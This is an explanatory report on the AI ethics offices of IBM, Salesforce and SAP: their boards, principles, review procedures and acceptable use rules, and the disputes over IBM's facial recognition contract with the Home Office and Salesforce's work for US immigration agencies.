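# AI ethics offices at IBM, Salesforce, SAP and Accenture

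## What an AI ethics office does, and how IBM's board works

An AI ethics office is a unit or committee inside a company that sets rules for the company's artificial intelligence and reviews cases against them. Companies usually call the wider effort Responsible AI, meaning the policies, reviews and tools they use to try to keep AI fair, safe, private and accountable. IBM, Salesforce, SAP and Accenture each have such an office in some form. All four are enterprise vendors, which sell software or services mainly to organisations.

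Companies began to set up these bodies between about 2016 and 2019, when few laws dealt specifically with AI but public unease was growing. IBM notes that in 2019 the EU's AI Act was still two years from being proposed, and many companies had only just written down their own principles. In *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics* (Baram, 2021), Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, says companies may be motivated by their values, by a wish to help with causes such as social justice, or by fear for their reputation if a product turns out to discriminate.

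An enterprise vendor sells a tool and the customer usually decides how to use it, whereas a consumer platform such as a social network runs its own product and can watch what people do with it. The same text-sorting software might be used to rank invoices or job applicants. The vendor's control is therefore limited to the tool's design, the decision to sell it, and the contract, where an acceptable use policy lists what the customer may not do. This is also why these offices mostly judge the use case, meaning one particular application of AI, separately from the technology behind it.

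### From principles to a board

IBM started early, making Rossi, a research scientist, its AI ethics global leader in 2015. She began by gathering 40 colleagues, and a year later IBM co-founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition for responsible AI. Rossi dislikes the phrase "ethical AI". "Technology is not ethical or unethical, it's the whole ecosystem around it," she told Baram, meaning the developers, policymakers, consumers and others who shape its use. She also thinks a company should sometimes refrain from doing what the law allows if it would damage its clients' trust. That standard is stricter than legal compliance, but it focuses on clients, and the people whom a client's system assesses are often not clients themselves.

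IBM's first set of AI principles, *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* ("cognitive" was its word for AI at the time), had three headings: purpose, transparency and skills. One bullet point under transparency covered clients' rights over their own business models and intellectual property. In a January 2018 article on the World Economic Forum's website, *We need a new era of data responsibility*, IBM urged other companies to adopt principles of data stewardship. Its Principles for Trust and Transparency, published later that year, made data ownership a separate principle and moved skills under the first heading.

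The board dates from 2019. Ganapini (2021), in *Responsible Use of Technology*, summarises a World Economic Forum case study and quotes the original plan for a board to "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the development of AI at IBM and its clients. Ganapini discloses working with Rossi's research team at the time. By November 2024, IBM (2024) described the board's mission as "governance and decision-making" in a review of its first five years. Rossi co-chaired the board with Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer, a lawyer and former IBM corporate secretary. All the members IBM names in the review work for the company, including its chief sustainability officer, a research fellow and the general manager in charge of product management for data and AI software.

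IBM renamed the board the Responsible Technology Board between about mid-2025 and February 2026. The company still used the old name in the *IBM Transparency Report*, a set of answers it wrote in 2025 for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, but its website had the new name by February 2026. The board now also covers other emerging technologies, such as quantum computing. Montgomery was still co-chair in November 2024, but by July 2026 IBM listed Betsy Greytok and Rossi as co-chairs.

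### What changed in the wording

IBM has rewritten the principles too, along with the "pillars" that spell out what it means by trustworthy AI.

| | Earlier wording | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| First principle | The purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence | The purpose of Technology is to augment human capabilities |
| Second principle | Data and insights belong to their creator | Technology should be based on responsible data governance |
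| Third principle | New technology, including AI systems, must be transparent and explainable | Technology should be open and transparent |
| Pillars | Explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency, privacy | Transparency, fairness and human value alignment, robustness, privacy |
| Impact dimensions | None | Human agency, societal wellbeing, environmental sustainability |

IBM has dropped its data ownership principle. In the older text, IBM told clients that they owned their data and the insights its AI drew from it, and that they did not have to give up rights in either to use IBM's services. In the current text, IBM calls for responsible "collection, sharing, and use of data" without saying who owns the data. The old principles were still on IBM's site in May 2026, and the new ones were up by July. By October, the new principles also appeared at an address that used to hold the old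 ones.

Customers probably lose little immediately from the rewritten web page, because their rights over data come from their contracts, which the page does not alter. In its 2025 answers to Stanford CRFM, IBM cited terms for watsonx, its AI platform, under which it does not use clients' work to improve its models and claims no ownership of the models' output. But customers can no longer point to the old public principle if IBM later offers a worse contract. That principle plainly ruled out giving IBM a share in a client's insights, and it is less clear that "responsible data governance" would rule out such a clause.

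Some smaller edits go in the same direction. "Must" has become "should" in the third principle. The explanation of the first principle used to include a promise to augment and "not replace" human intelligence, but the current version omits "not replace". Explainability used to be both part of a principle and a pillar. It is now a clause under transparency, which states that systems should "provide explanations and sufficient observability". A bank that has to tell applicants why it refused them a loan might prefer the earlier emphasis on explainability.

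Among the gains, users should now be told when they are dealing with an AI system, privacy includes respect for copyright, and robustness covers the unpredictable behaviour of other AI systems. Rossi told Baram in 2021 that human agency and accountability mattered beyond the five pillars, but only human agency now has a heading. Under the transparency pillar, AI should also come out of "an open innovation ecosystem", which reflects IBM's commercial position on open-source models at least as much as an ethical requirement.

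### One use case, step by step

Suppose a team in IBM's consulting arm wants to build a tool that ranks job applicants for a bank. The example is invented, but it follows the steps IBM describes.

The team first goes to the AI Ethics Focal Point of its business unit, an employee of that unit trained in AI ethics. The focal point carries out a Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment. According to IBM, the assessment covers the type of data behind the technology, where it will run, who will use it, and whether someone could later turn it to a harmful secondary use. For the bank's tool, the focal point would ask whether the model learned from past hiring decisions that favoured one group, in which countries the bank means to use the tool, and whether recruiters will look at the applications or simply accept the ranking. A harmful secondary use might be running the tool on the bank's existing staff to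 choose whom to dismiss.

The board has also produced the AI Risk Atlas, a free catalogue of more than 60 risks that grew out of one of its white papers. IBM has built the atlas into its commercial product watsonx.governance, which uses a questionnaire to identify the risks that apply to a use case and draw up a risk profile.

The next step is to set guardrails, the conditions on which the project may go ahead. Here they could be a test for bias before launch and a human decision on every rejection. The focal point may settle the matter at this level or forward the project to the board "as necessary". IBM does not define "necessary" in the review, whereas SAP publishes its criteria for escalation. This matters because the focal point belongs to the unit that wants the business, and the board may never hear of a case that he or she lets through. The arrangement is sensible because IBM had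 more than 345,000 employees in 2021, no central committee could read every proposal, and people inside a unit know its products and customers. But it also makes the strictness of the system depend on the focal points.

The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the board and, according to IBM, helps set the company's strategy and its tolerance for risk. Two other groups have no say in the decision on the bank's tool. The Advocacy Network is made up of employees who promote the principles in their own teams and help spread ethics projects through the company. A project office under the chief privacy officer helps set the board's agendas, passes information between the roles and keeps the board up to date on the industry.

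IBM calls the board a decision-making body, which suggests that it could refuse the tool outright. But for Granite, IBM's own family of language models, the company told Stanford CRFM that the board provides "feedback and development considerations" before release, which sounds more like advice. A record of the board's decisions would settle the question, and the five-year review would have been the natural place for one. In the review, IBM counts the suppliers it has trained in technology ethics (more than 600 by the end of 2023) but not the use cases reviewed, changed or refused, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the board has ever turned anything down.

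IBM has even less control once the customer has the product. The watsonx terms forbid mass surveillance, racial profiling and the use of AI to impersonate people for deceptive purposes. They also forbid fully automated decisions in critical processes, or where someone's life, property or legal rights are at stake. A customer planning a use that the EU's AI Act defines as high-risk should contact the chief privacy office first. Recruitment counts as high-risk, so the bank would have to contact the office if it ran its tool on watsonx in Europe.

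IBM relies on customers to report their own high-risk activity, and on suspension after a violation, to enforce these terms. It promises not to monitor or log clients' inputs or outputs, which protects their confidentiality but leaves IBM little chance of noticing a breach of the terms. Anyone can also download Granite under an open licence, under which IBM imposes no restrictions.

### Facial recognition, 2019 to 2026

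The most public test of IBM's approach concerned facial recognition. In November 2019, when San Francisco and other places were banning the technology or considering a ban, IBM published a white paper, *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*. It argued for "precision regulation", which would limit harmful uses but keep the technology legal. IBM said blanket bans risked cutting people off from benefits that could save lives. Axios noted in *IBM calls for regulation to avoid facial recognition bans* (2019) that technology companies also stood to gain from keeping the market open.

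Seven months later, IBM went further than its own paper. On 8 June 2020, two weeks after the murder of George Floyd, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that IBM "firmly opposes and will not condone" the use of any facial recognition, including other vendors', for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic rights (quoted in Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). In its introduction to the letter, reproduced in Bernoff's *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, IBM announced that it had withdrawn its "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis software.

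IBM gave up a line of off-the-shelf facial recognition products and condemned certain purposes, but it did not rule out building a face-matching system for a particular client. It would also keep supporting existing customers, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. This commitment was narrower than the complete exit some took it for. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2020), for example, repeated a headline that IBM would no longer "offer, develop, or research" the technology.

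The letter left room for contracts like IBM's with the Home Office, the British ministry for policing and immigration. About two months after the letter, Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported that the contract was for a system police could use to search for biometric matches. That September, IBM asked the US government to restrict exports of the facial recognition systems most likely to be used for mass surveillance, Shepardson (2020) reported in *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*. IBM meant "one-to-many" systems, which compare one photograph with a database of faces.

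On 28 June 2023, the Home Office concluded a much larger contract with IBM for a Biometrics Matcher Platform. The contract is worth £54.7 million without VAT, according to a correction from the Home Office (2023). The award notice four days earlier (Home Office, 2023) had given £65.7 million as the value without VAT, but that figure included the tax. The contract runs for five years, with options for up to three more. In the first of five stages, IBM takes over existing services from the previous supplier, and in the second it adds further fingerprint searches for the police. The third and fourth stages bring immigration and passport records, including faces, onto the platform, and the fifth is "facial matching for law enforcement". UKAuthority lists asylum claims, border control, bail and police vetting among the platform's uses.

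Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, an investigation published with The Verge in August 2023, contrasted this contract with the letter. IBM spokesman Imtiaz Mufti replied that the company no longer offers general purpose facial recognition and that the platform is not used in mass surveillance. He said it helps police and immigration officers identify suspects from a database and cannot accept video, which is typically needed to pick faces out of a crowd. In a separate statement reported by WRAL TechWire (2023), IBM called the work "consistent with our 2020 commitment". Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International disagreed, arguing that one-to-many facial recognition is never compatible with human rights law.

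The contract seems to respect the text of IBM's 2020 promise but go against what many readers took it to mean. IBM has a fair case on the wording, because a platform for one ministry is not a general purpose product, and most people would not call checking a suspect's photograph against a database mass surveillance. Mahmoudi's standard is also stricter than anything in Krishna's letter. But IBM itself had singled out one-to-many matching as the type most open to abuse, and this platform will hold the faces of visa applicants and passport holders, most of whom are not suspected of anything.

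A question to ministers in March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), referred to an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for the Home Office's "strategic facial matching". If that is the matcher on IBM's platform, IBM is integrating another company's facial recognition. This would support its claim to have left the product market, though Krishna's letter expressly covered the misuse of other vendors' technology. The minister replied that the Home Secretary had commissioned an inspection of how police use retrospective facial recognition, which will examine wrongful arrests among other issues.

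It is unclear what part the ethics board played in this. Every question in the use-case assessment applies to the contract, especially the one about secondary uses, because a platform that cannot take in video today might be able to after an upgrade. Ganapini had cited IBM's rethinking of facial recognition in 2021 as a sign of its commitment to ethical design. But Mufti did not mention a review by the board in the reply that Wilding printed, and IBM does not mention facial recognition in the board's five-year review. The board may well have examined the contract and attached conditions to it, but if it did, the public cannot know what they were. Krishna's post containing the letter disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, judging by the web archives that TechSpot consulted.

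### The transparency score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside assessment of how open AI companies are, gave IBM 95 points out of 100 in December 2025. This was the highest score in the index's three editions. The 13 companies averaged 40.69, and the lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, got 14.

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build applications. The researchers define 100 indicators, from training data sources to usage policies, and give a company a point for each one if it discloses enough about its flagship model and its practices. Companies may write their own reports for the researchers to score, and IBM did. It revealed, for instance, that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build. On six indicators, IBM was the only company to disclose enough.

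Part of this lead comes from IBM's focus on enterprise customers. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), enterprise-focused companies score well above the others and average around five times as many points on questions about data, computing power and other inputs. IBM does not train Granite on its clients' prompts, so it could earn the points on user data just by stating that it uses none. Companies that write their own reports also tend to score higher.

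The bigger limitation is that companies earn points for disclosure, regardless of what they disclose. IBM earned one by stating that it has no mechanism for detecting text that Granite has written. A company gets the internal oversight point if it describes a body that reviews its models before release or says it has none. The researchers' sample answer describes an advisory board whose recommendations "are not binding". IBM got the point by describing its board's membership and mission, and did not have to show that the board had ever changed or delayed a model. The indicator that comes closest to a record of decisions covers statistics on how often a company enforces its acceptable use policy. IBM got no point for it because it publishes no such statistics.

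IBM's marketing page *Granite trust, safety and security* presents the company's top ranking as a reason to trust the models. That is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know how IBM made Granite. According to the same answers to Stanford CRFM, an outside auditor, Schellman, had access to the training data while assessing IBM against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Neither the score nor the audit shows what the board decided about particular use cases, and the index does not cover systems that IBM builds for a single client, such as the Home Office platform.

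## Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use and its limits on customers

Salesforce sells software that organisations use to keep track of their customers and anyone else they deal with. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) became a customer in March 2018. Within months, the government was separating migrant children from their parents at the border under the Trump administration's "zero tolerance" policy. In June more than 650 Salesforce employees, about 2% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Marc Benioff, to reconsider the CBP contract.

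Meyer (2018), in *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities*, reported that the agency was buying human resources software, as well as tools for managing border activities and dealing with citizens. According to MediaPost's *Salesforce Hires Paula Goldman As Chief Ethical Officer*, the agency used the products partly to modernise its recruiting. The tools for managing border activities are closer to the family separation policy than the recruiting tools are, though none of the products is software for separating families. Faster recruiting can also help the agency enforce more.

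Benioff kept the contract. In a memo of 27 June, reported in Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is 'Proud' of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018), he called the separations "immoral" but said that Salesforce's software played no part in them. In its public statement, the company said only that it was not "aware of any Salesforce services being used by CBP for this purpose". A vendor that does not monitor how customers use its services could honestly say this even if they were being used for that purpose.

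Salesforce also pledged $1 million to help the separated families. RAICES, a Texas non-profit, was to receive $250,000 of it but refused the money unless Salesforce dropped the contract, as Bach reported in *Why a Nonprofit That Helps Separated Migrant Families Turned Down a $250,000* (2018). The director of RAICES called the offer an effort to "buy your way out of ethical responsibility". Some customers, including Greenpeace International and the New York State Nurses Association, also asked Salesforce to cut ties with the agency. In August Benioff signed an open letter from technology executives against the administration's immigration policies. The campaign group Fight for the Future called the gesture "a bit empty" in *Salesforce CEO signs letter against immigration policies, while maintaining multimillion dollar contract* (2018).

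### The office and its place in the company

Benioff announced the Office of Ethical and Humane Use in July 2018, a few weeks after he had turned the employees down. The World Economic Forum's 2022 case study of Salesforce, written with the company's help, describes the letter as the catalyst. Benioff wanted a central office that would anticipate controversies, so that the company could stop playing "ethics whack-a-mole". The employees had asked for something similar in their letter, which called for rules on how Salesforce designs its products as well as on who uses them. Emily Witt, a researcher who helped write the letter, later worked on ethical product design at the company.

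Paula Goldman became Salesforce's first chief ethical and humane use officer on 7 January 2019. She came from Omidyar Network, an investment firm set up by the founder of eBay, and had already sat on the new office's advisory council. She reported to Tony Prophet, the chief equality officer, who had met some of the protesting employees the previous summer.

The office later moved into the organisation that builds Salesforce's products. The case study does not date the move but shows the new structure in place in 2021, within about three years of Goldman's arrival. The office also absorbed the teams for ethical AI, accessibility and inclusive design. Goldman joined as a vice president, and her 2026 UN Global Compact biography describes her as an executive vice president of product as well as the ethics chief.

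This probably gave the office more influence over products but less independence. Someone who sits with the product teams hears about a feature while it is still easy to change, and an executive vice president is harder to ignore than a vice president. But the equality office did not sell software, whereas Goldman's reviewers and the team that drafts the rules for customers now belong to the organisation that has to release products on time.

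Direct access to the board could offset this. In 2022 the office met every quarter with the board's Privacy and Ethical Use Committee. Salesforce now lists a Cybersecurity and Privacy Committee, which appears to be its successor. The committee's name no longer includes ethical use, though the directors may still discuss it.

### Reviewing Salesforce's own products

Half of the office's work concerns what Salesforce itself builds. The office started in 2018 with five general principles (human rights, privacy, safety, honesty and inclusion), which it chose after asking all 30,000 employees to rank a shortlist. The company had a separate set for AI (responsibility, accountability, transparency, empowerment and inclusivity). It published guidelines for generative AI, which produces text or images, early in the 2023 boom.

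The current principles apply to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. They call for accurate results, testing for harmful behaviour, openness about when a person is dealing with AI, human oversight, and sparing use of energy and computing power. Agentforce, the company's product for building agents, applies the accuracy principle partly by restricting what an agent can do. The software first sorts a user's request into a category, and each category has its own instructions, business rules and tools. For example, an agent answering a question about delivery would not have access to the tool that changes a customer's bank details.

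The office reviews products during development. In a workshop called consequence scanning, a product team lists the intended and unintended effects of a feature and decides which ones to reduce. Witt told Salesforce that she wanted teams to be able to grade a risk and hold a product back "until it's been tweaked". In 2022, the office suggested that product teams submit products for ethical review, as one of several goals, but did not require it.

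The process has since become more formal, with standard steps for intake, triage, review, testing and fixes. *Trust in the Era of Agents*, Salesforce's summary of its second yearly report on trusted AI, states that in the 2026 financial year the company reviewed more than 370 internal AI use cases and more than 240 customer-facing AI capabilities before deployment. IBM's five-year review had no such count. But Salesforce's summary does not give the number that reviewers changed, delayed or refused.

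By September 2024 Salesforce had run 19 internal and two external adversarial tests, in which people tried to make its generative AI misbehave, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Agentforce, the AI features of Slack (the company's messaging product) and the AI platform are also certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which has the same limits here as at IBM.

Customers see the office's work partly through model cards, which describe a model's inputs and outputs, the conditions in which it works best and the ethical questions it raises. Salesforce (2026) provides these cards for models it owns, and has added figures on energy use and carbon emissions. Customers can also use models from suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but have to rely on the suppliers' own documents for those.

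The other is the default setting. Suppose a clothes shop uses Agentforce to build an agent that handles returns. The agent comes with a filter for abusive language, settings for when a member of staff takes over, and a notice telling shoppers they are dealing with AI. The shop can customise the guardrails and oversight settings to suit its "risk tolerance". It could let the agent approve small refunds and pass large ones to staff, or let it approve every refund without staff review.

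Salesforce describes the AI notice as something that lets customers inform users, which suggests that the shop could leave it out. But the company's AI policy, which binds the shop by contract, requires it to tell people when they are dealing directly with an automated system, unless there is a human in the loop. The contract is needed for a shop that would rather not disclose, since the default notice already covers one that never thinks about it.

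Other defaults are less restrictive. Goldman told Salesforce that its marketing software "guides customers to consider" grouping their audiences by behaviour and interests instead of gender or race. Marketers can presumably ignore the suggestion, though many people leave defaults unchanged, and marketers lose little by following this one.

### How a rule gets into the contract

The office's other job is to limit what customers do. The case study describes how a new rule comes about:

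1. An employee raises a concern by email, on Slack, in a meeting or through a confidential portal shared with the legal team. The office's own researchers can also raise one.
2. The policy team judges how urgent it is and checks whether an existing rule already answers it.
3. If there is no precedent, the team investigates. It asks how directly Salesforce's technology is linked to the harm, how badly the use conflicts with the company's principles, whether acting would help, what the legal and political issues are, and what other technology companies do. It also consults outside experts and people whom the rule would affect.
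4. A subcommittee of the Ethical Use Advisory Council comments on the draft, usually over several meetings, until its members agree on a recommendation.
5. The company's top executives approve or reject it. If they approve, the rule enters the acceptable use policy and the office warns the customers concerned.

The council consists of executives, front-line employees and outsiders such as academics and human rights advocates. Salesforce pays the outsiders and the junior employees for their time. The full council meets quarterly and has no vote on the outcome. In 2022 the final decision lay with the two co-chief executives, one of whom was Benioff.

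The team writes rules for a whole product rather than judging customers one by one. This is fairer, because a customer can read the rule in advance and the customer's competitors have to follow it too. But an employee who objects to one contract, as employees did in 2018, has to restate the objection as a rule that Salesforce could apply to every customer.

Salesforce has broad formal power to enforce its rules. A violation is a "material breach" of the customer's main contract, normally a ground for ending it, and a new version of the policy takes effect as soon as the company posts it. In practice, the office first tries to help customers back into compliance. Some violations are harder to detect than others. Anyone can see that an online shop sells rifles, but nobody outside a lender can easily see whether a person really looked at the computer's recommendation.

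### Guns, prisons and the AI policy

The rule on firearms dates from 11 April 2019. TechYes' *Salesforce ban retail customers selling semi automatic guns rifles*, a copy of a report by The Verge, says that Salesforce told at least one retailer, Camping World, to stop selling the guns or stop using its software. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the change affected new customers and a small number of existing ones. Shopify, another e-commerce company, had restricted gun sales the year before, which gave Salesforce a precedent for the last question in its investigation.

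Salesforce (2025) kept the rule in its acceptable use policy dated 8 July 2025. Customers worldwide may not use its services to "commercially advertise or sell" the listed weapons "to private citizens". The list includes automatic firearms, 3D-printed guns, guns without serial numbers, magazines for more than ten rounds, and semi-automatic firearms that take a detachable magazine and have any of several military-style features. The rule does not cover most ordinary hunting rifles, or sales to the police or the army.

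The same policy bars the main operators of private, for-profit prisons or detention centres in the United States from using Salesforce to "directly manage" them. The definition includes places that hold people awaiting an administrative hearing, so it seems to cover privately owned immigration detention centres. The policy also forbids any use that would "disparage Salesforce", which is not an ethical limit.

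A separate policy for AI followed in August 2023. Salesforce (2023) consulted a subcommittee of the advisory council before releasing it, and said that it also brought the company into line with what partners such as OpenAI and Anthropic expect. Some of the rules may therefore owe as much to suppliers' terms as to the office. In the version dated 5 August 2025, Salesforce (2025) sets these limits, among others:

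| What the customer wants to do | What the AI policy allows |
|---|---|
| Automate decisions "with legal or similarly significant effects" | Only if a human makes the final decision, weighs other factors and can explain the AI's role to those affected |
| Automate decisions on payday loans | Nothing, even if a human makes the final decision |
| Predict whether someone will commit a crime | Nothing based solely on profiling or personality |
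| Detect emotions at work or in education | Only for medical or safety reasons |
| Identify people by their biometrics in public, in real time, for law enforcement | Only where the law expressly permits it |
| Write political campaign material with generative AI | Nothing for public or semi-public audiences |

Several of these limits closely match the EU AI Act's prohibitions, so a European customer gives up little by accepting them. Outside Europe, they go beyond what the law usually requires. The payday loan rule stands out because Salesforce has decided that human review, its usual remedy, is not enough for that industry.

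### Immigration enforcement after 2018

Salesforce's business with the border agency grew after the protest. *A US cloud computing and AI company*, a profile by the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group that campaigns for immigrants' rights, documents the spending. The March 2018 contract was worth $836,000 and went to another firm, Agility Technologies, for planning, training and testing. Later that year Salesforce sold the agency more than $48 million in licences. Between 2018 and June 2021 the agency spent $100.7 million on Salesforce products and services, much of it through contractors, including Accenture, which had a $13 million contract in 2020.

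That figure leaves out the Unified Immigration Portal, which the consulting firm Deloitte began building on Salesforce's software in 2019. The portal lets several agencies share information about migrants, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country. According to the AFSC, government auditors reported in 2021 that the portal tracked unaccompanied children from apprehension to placement in a shelter. Such tracking can protect children, because agencies need a child's records to return the child to its parents. But it makes the 2018 defence harder to repeat, since the software now held information central to immigration enforcement. Benioff had also tweeted in July 2018 that Salesforce had no agreement with ICE. That may have been accurate, but ICE could benefit from a system another agency had bought.

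In October 2025 the New York Times published details of Salesforce documents about ICE, which the Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch* summarises. A five-page memo of 26 August explained how Salesforce could help the agency hire 10,000 officers "expeditiously", nearly tripling its workforce. A presentation described how AI could analyse tips from the public and strengthen investigations, and a spreadsheet listed possible contracts. The summary does not mention any contract resulting from these offers.

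Salesforce pointed out that it had also worked with the Obama and Biden administrations. It did not dispute that the documents were authentic but said it could not comment on them, according to KTVU's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE*. The same month, employees and others signed an open letter to Benioff, TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave* reports, and petitions urged the company to cut its ties with ICE.

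The dispute resurfaced in February 2026, when Benioff joked at a company meeting in Las Vegas that ICE agents were in the building watching employees who had come from abroad. 404 Media's *Marc Benioff 'Jokes' ICE Is Watching Salesforce Employees* reported an angry response on the company's internal Slack. More than 1,400 employees then signed a letter demanding an end to business with ICE and objecting in particular to the offers on recruitment and tips. Salesforce did not respond to HR Brew's request for comment for *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff's insensitive ICE comment* (2026).

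The ethics office had no part in Benioff's original refusal because it did not yet exist. Its role in the later sales to the border agency and the offers to ICE is not publicly known. It may have reviewed and approved them, objected and been overruled, or never seen them. By contrast, Salesforce willingly described the consultation behind its firearms rule and AI policy.

The written rules would probably not have stopped the offers. Neither policy restricts which employers can use recruiting software. A program that sorts tips for an officer to read could comply with the AI policy if the officer makes the final decision, but scoring each person's likelihood of committing a crime would probably break it.

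### Whether a vendor should refuse

There is a serious case for selling to these agencies. They are lawful parts of a government whose president voters can replace, while Benioff doesn't answer to voters. By 2021 Salesforce was authorised to provide cloud services to 55 federal agencies. If it cut off those whose policies it disliked, it would have a kind of veto over public policy that nobody gave it, and a future chief executive might use that veto against agencies the 2018 protesters support.

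Salesforce cannot rely on this argument completely, because it already restricts customers whose business is legal. Most American states allow shops to sell at least some of the rifles on its list, and many allow payday loans. Its rules better fit the narrower principle that a company may turn away private business it finds harmful but should defer to governments on public policy. This produces an odd result for immigration, because a private company apparently may not use Salesforce's software to run a detention centre, while the agency that sends people there may be a customer.

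Employees who want the company to refuse could reply that declining a sale does not overrule anybody. ICE has other suppliers, including Microsoft, IBM and Palantir, as Salesforce noted. Companies sometimes give up legal business, as IBM did with general-purpose facial recognition. In February 2026 the French technology company Capgemini announced that it would sell its American subsidiary, which had a contract with ICE, according to Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026).

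On this view, an office that has no authority over the most disputed contracts governs only the easy cases. The public record mostly supports this for government work. The firearms rule affected few existing customers, whereas the US government is Salesforce's biggest customer. In January 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced a ten-year contract with the Army worth up to $5.6 billion. The criticism is less fair to the rules on payday loans and private prisons, under which Salesforce turns away paying customers, and to the product reviews, which may prevent harm that the public never hears about.

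The office's procedure also makes a rule against the ICE work unlikely. Recruiting software is only indirectly linked to what the recruits later do, which would count against a proposal on the first question in the investigation. If the proposal passed the investigation and the advisory council, it would still need top executives' approval, and documents reported in 2025 show Benioff himself offering ICE the company's help.

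## SAP's steering committee and its rules for prohibited and high-risk AI

The German company SAP makes software that many large organisations use for their accounts, supply chains and personnel records. It had more than 400,000 customers in 2018, so an AI feature in its products can affect many employees and job applicants who have never dealt with SAP. The company publishes its internal AI policy and a handbook for the people who build its products, so an outsider can follow a use case through SAP's process in more detail than at IBM.

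### From seven principles to version 3.0

SAP published seven guiding principles for AI in September 2018, among them "We design for people" and "We enable business beyond bias". It also set up a panel of outside experts and an internal steering committee. The committee consisted of executives from development, strategy and human resources, according to a press release carried by Dataversity. It was to "advise our teams" on particular use cases, according to the text of the principles reprinted by SupplyChainIT. SAP says it was the first European technology company to publish such principles and form such a panel.

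SAP's binding rules came later, when its first Global AI Ethics Policy took effect on 1 January 2022 (SAP, 2022). Even then, a use case went to the committee mainly when somebody had doubts about it. Employees who thought a use case might break the policy raised it with their own division, and emailed the AI Ethics Office if the division could not settle it. SAP thus relied heavily on its divisions, as IBM does on its focal points. In 2024 SAP rewrote the policy around ten principles from the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted in 2021.

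Version 3.0 of SAP's policy took effect on 15 June 2026 (SAP, 2026). It keeps the ten principles but shortens the name of the first from "Proportionality and Do Not Harm" to "Proportionality". This probably changes little, since the policy still forbids systems designed to harm people.

The policy's scope has grown since 2022. The first version covered SAP's own AI and SAP products that contained other companies' AI. Version 3.0 also applies to suppliers' AI that SAP resells or uses internally. "Endorsed" partners must follow the policy and go through SAP's ethics assessment, but SAP only recommends the policy to other partners.

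Customers are "solely responsible" for using SAP's AI lawfully and for its intended purpose. Separate AI Terms list the uses that SAP forbids, much as Salesforce's contracts do. In 2022 SAP acknowledged more openly that it "may have limited knowledge" of what customers do with its AI, because they manage their own data.

### The office, the committee and the panel

The AI Ethics Office does the daily work of running the assessment process, advising product teams and convening the steering committee. Under the 2022 policy, it belonged to the chief sustainability officer's team.

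The steering committee consists of senior managers who have other jobs. SAP lists 12 members, who between them run or represent:

- design
- sales of SAP's AI products
- data protection
- government affairs
- the customer data office
- sustainability
- audit and risk
- corporate strategy
- legal affairs
- AI
- quality management
- inclusion and social impact

This group is broader than the one SAP described in 2018. Including the chief revenue officer for AI is awkward because he has an obvious interest in getting features to market. But he is one of 12 members, and sales staff might ignore conditions set by a committee without anyone from sales. The data protection officer is a useful counterweight, since EU law bars a company from telling that officer how to carry out the role's legal duties. No member comes from outside SAP, and none specifically represents the people whom customers' systems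 assess, although the inclusion officer may come close.

The outsiders sit on the advisory panel. SAP describes a two-day meeting at which the panel discussed generative AI and human rights, and commented on the company's plans for training its workforce. SAP's material is inconsistent about whether the panel also looks at individual cases. In one course, SAP says the committee and the panel both review high-risk scenarios, but in another it limits the panel to "independent feedback". The 2022 policy supports the narrower role, as it only calls for the committee to obtain insights from the panel.

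### How SAP classifies a use case

According to the *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2026), every use case must now undergo an impact assessment at the start of development. This closes the largest gap in the 2022 procedure, which let teams avoid scrutiny if they had no doubts.

The assessment starts with the red lines, the purposes for which SAP will not build or sell AI at all. Version 3.0 prohibits AI for:

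- surveillance that targets individuals or groups
- discrimination
- identifying people from data that somebody has already anonymised
- deceiving or unfairly manipulating people
- undermining public debate or elections
- social scoring, which means judging people morally by their behaviour or characteristics

It also rules out systems designed to harm their users or other people affected by them. If a use case crosses a red line, the team has to stop work on it.

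SAP's list of red lines has changed over the years. An earlier edition of the *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz, Welsch and Wieczorek, 2023) included damage to the environment but not yet social scoring. SAP still listed environmental damage in September 2024, but version 3.0 has red lines only for personal freedom and society. Sustainability remains one of the ten principles, so teams still have to consider it. The old red line, which called for "minimum to no explicit damage to the environment", was hard to take literally because training any large model uses a good deal of electricity.

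A use case that crosses no red line may still be high-risk. SAP gave five criteria in September 2024, and meeting any one of them is enough:

1. The system processes personal data.
2. It processes sensitive personal data, such as information about religion or sexual orientation.
3. It makes automated decisions.
4. It could harm people's well-being, for example socially, financially or physically.
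5. It belongs to a sensitive sector such as human resources, healthcare or law enforcement.

The ethics organisation checks the team's classification. If it agrees that a case is high-risk, the steering committee reviews the case. Other cases continue as standard ones.

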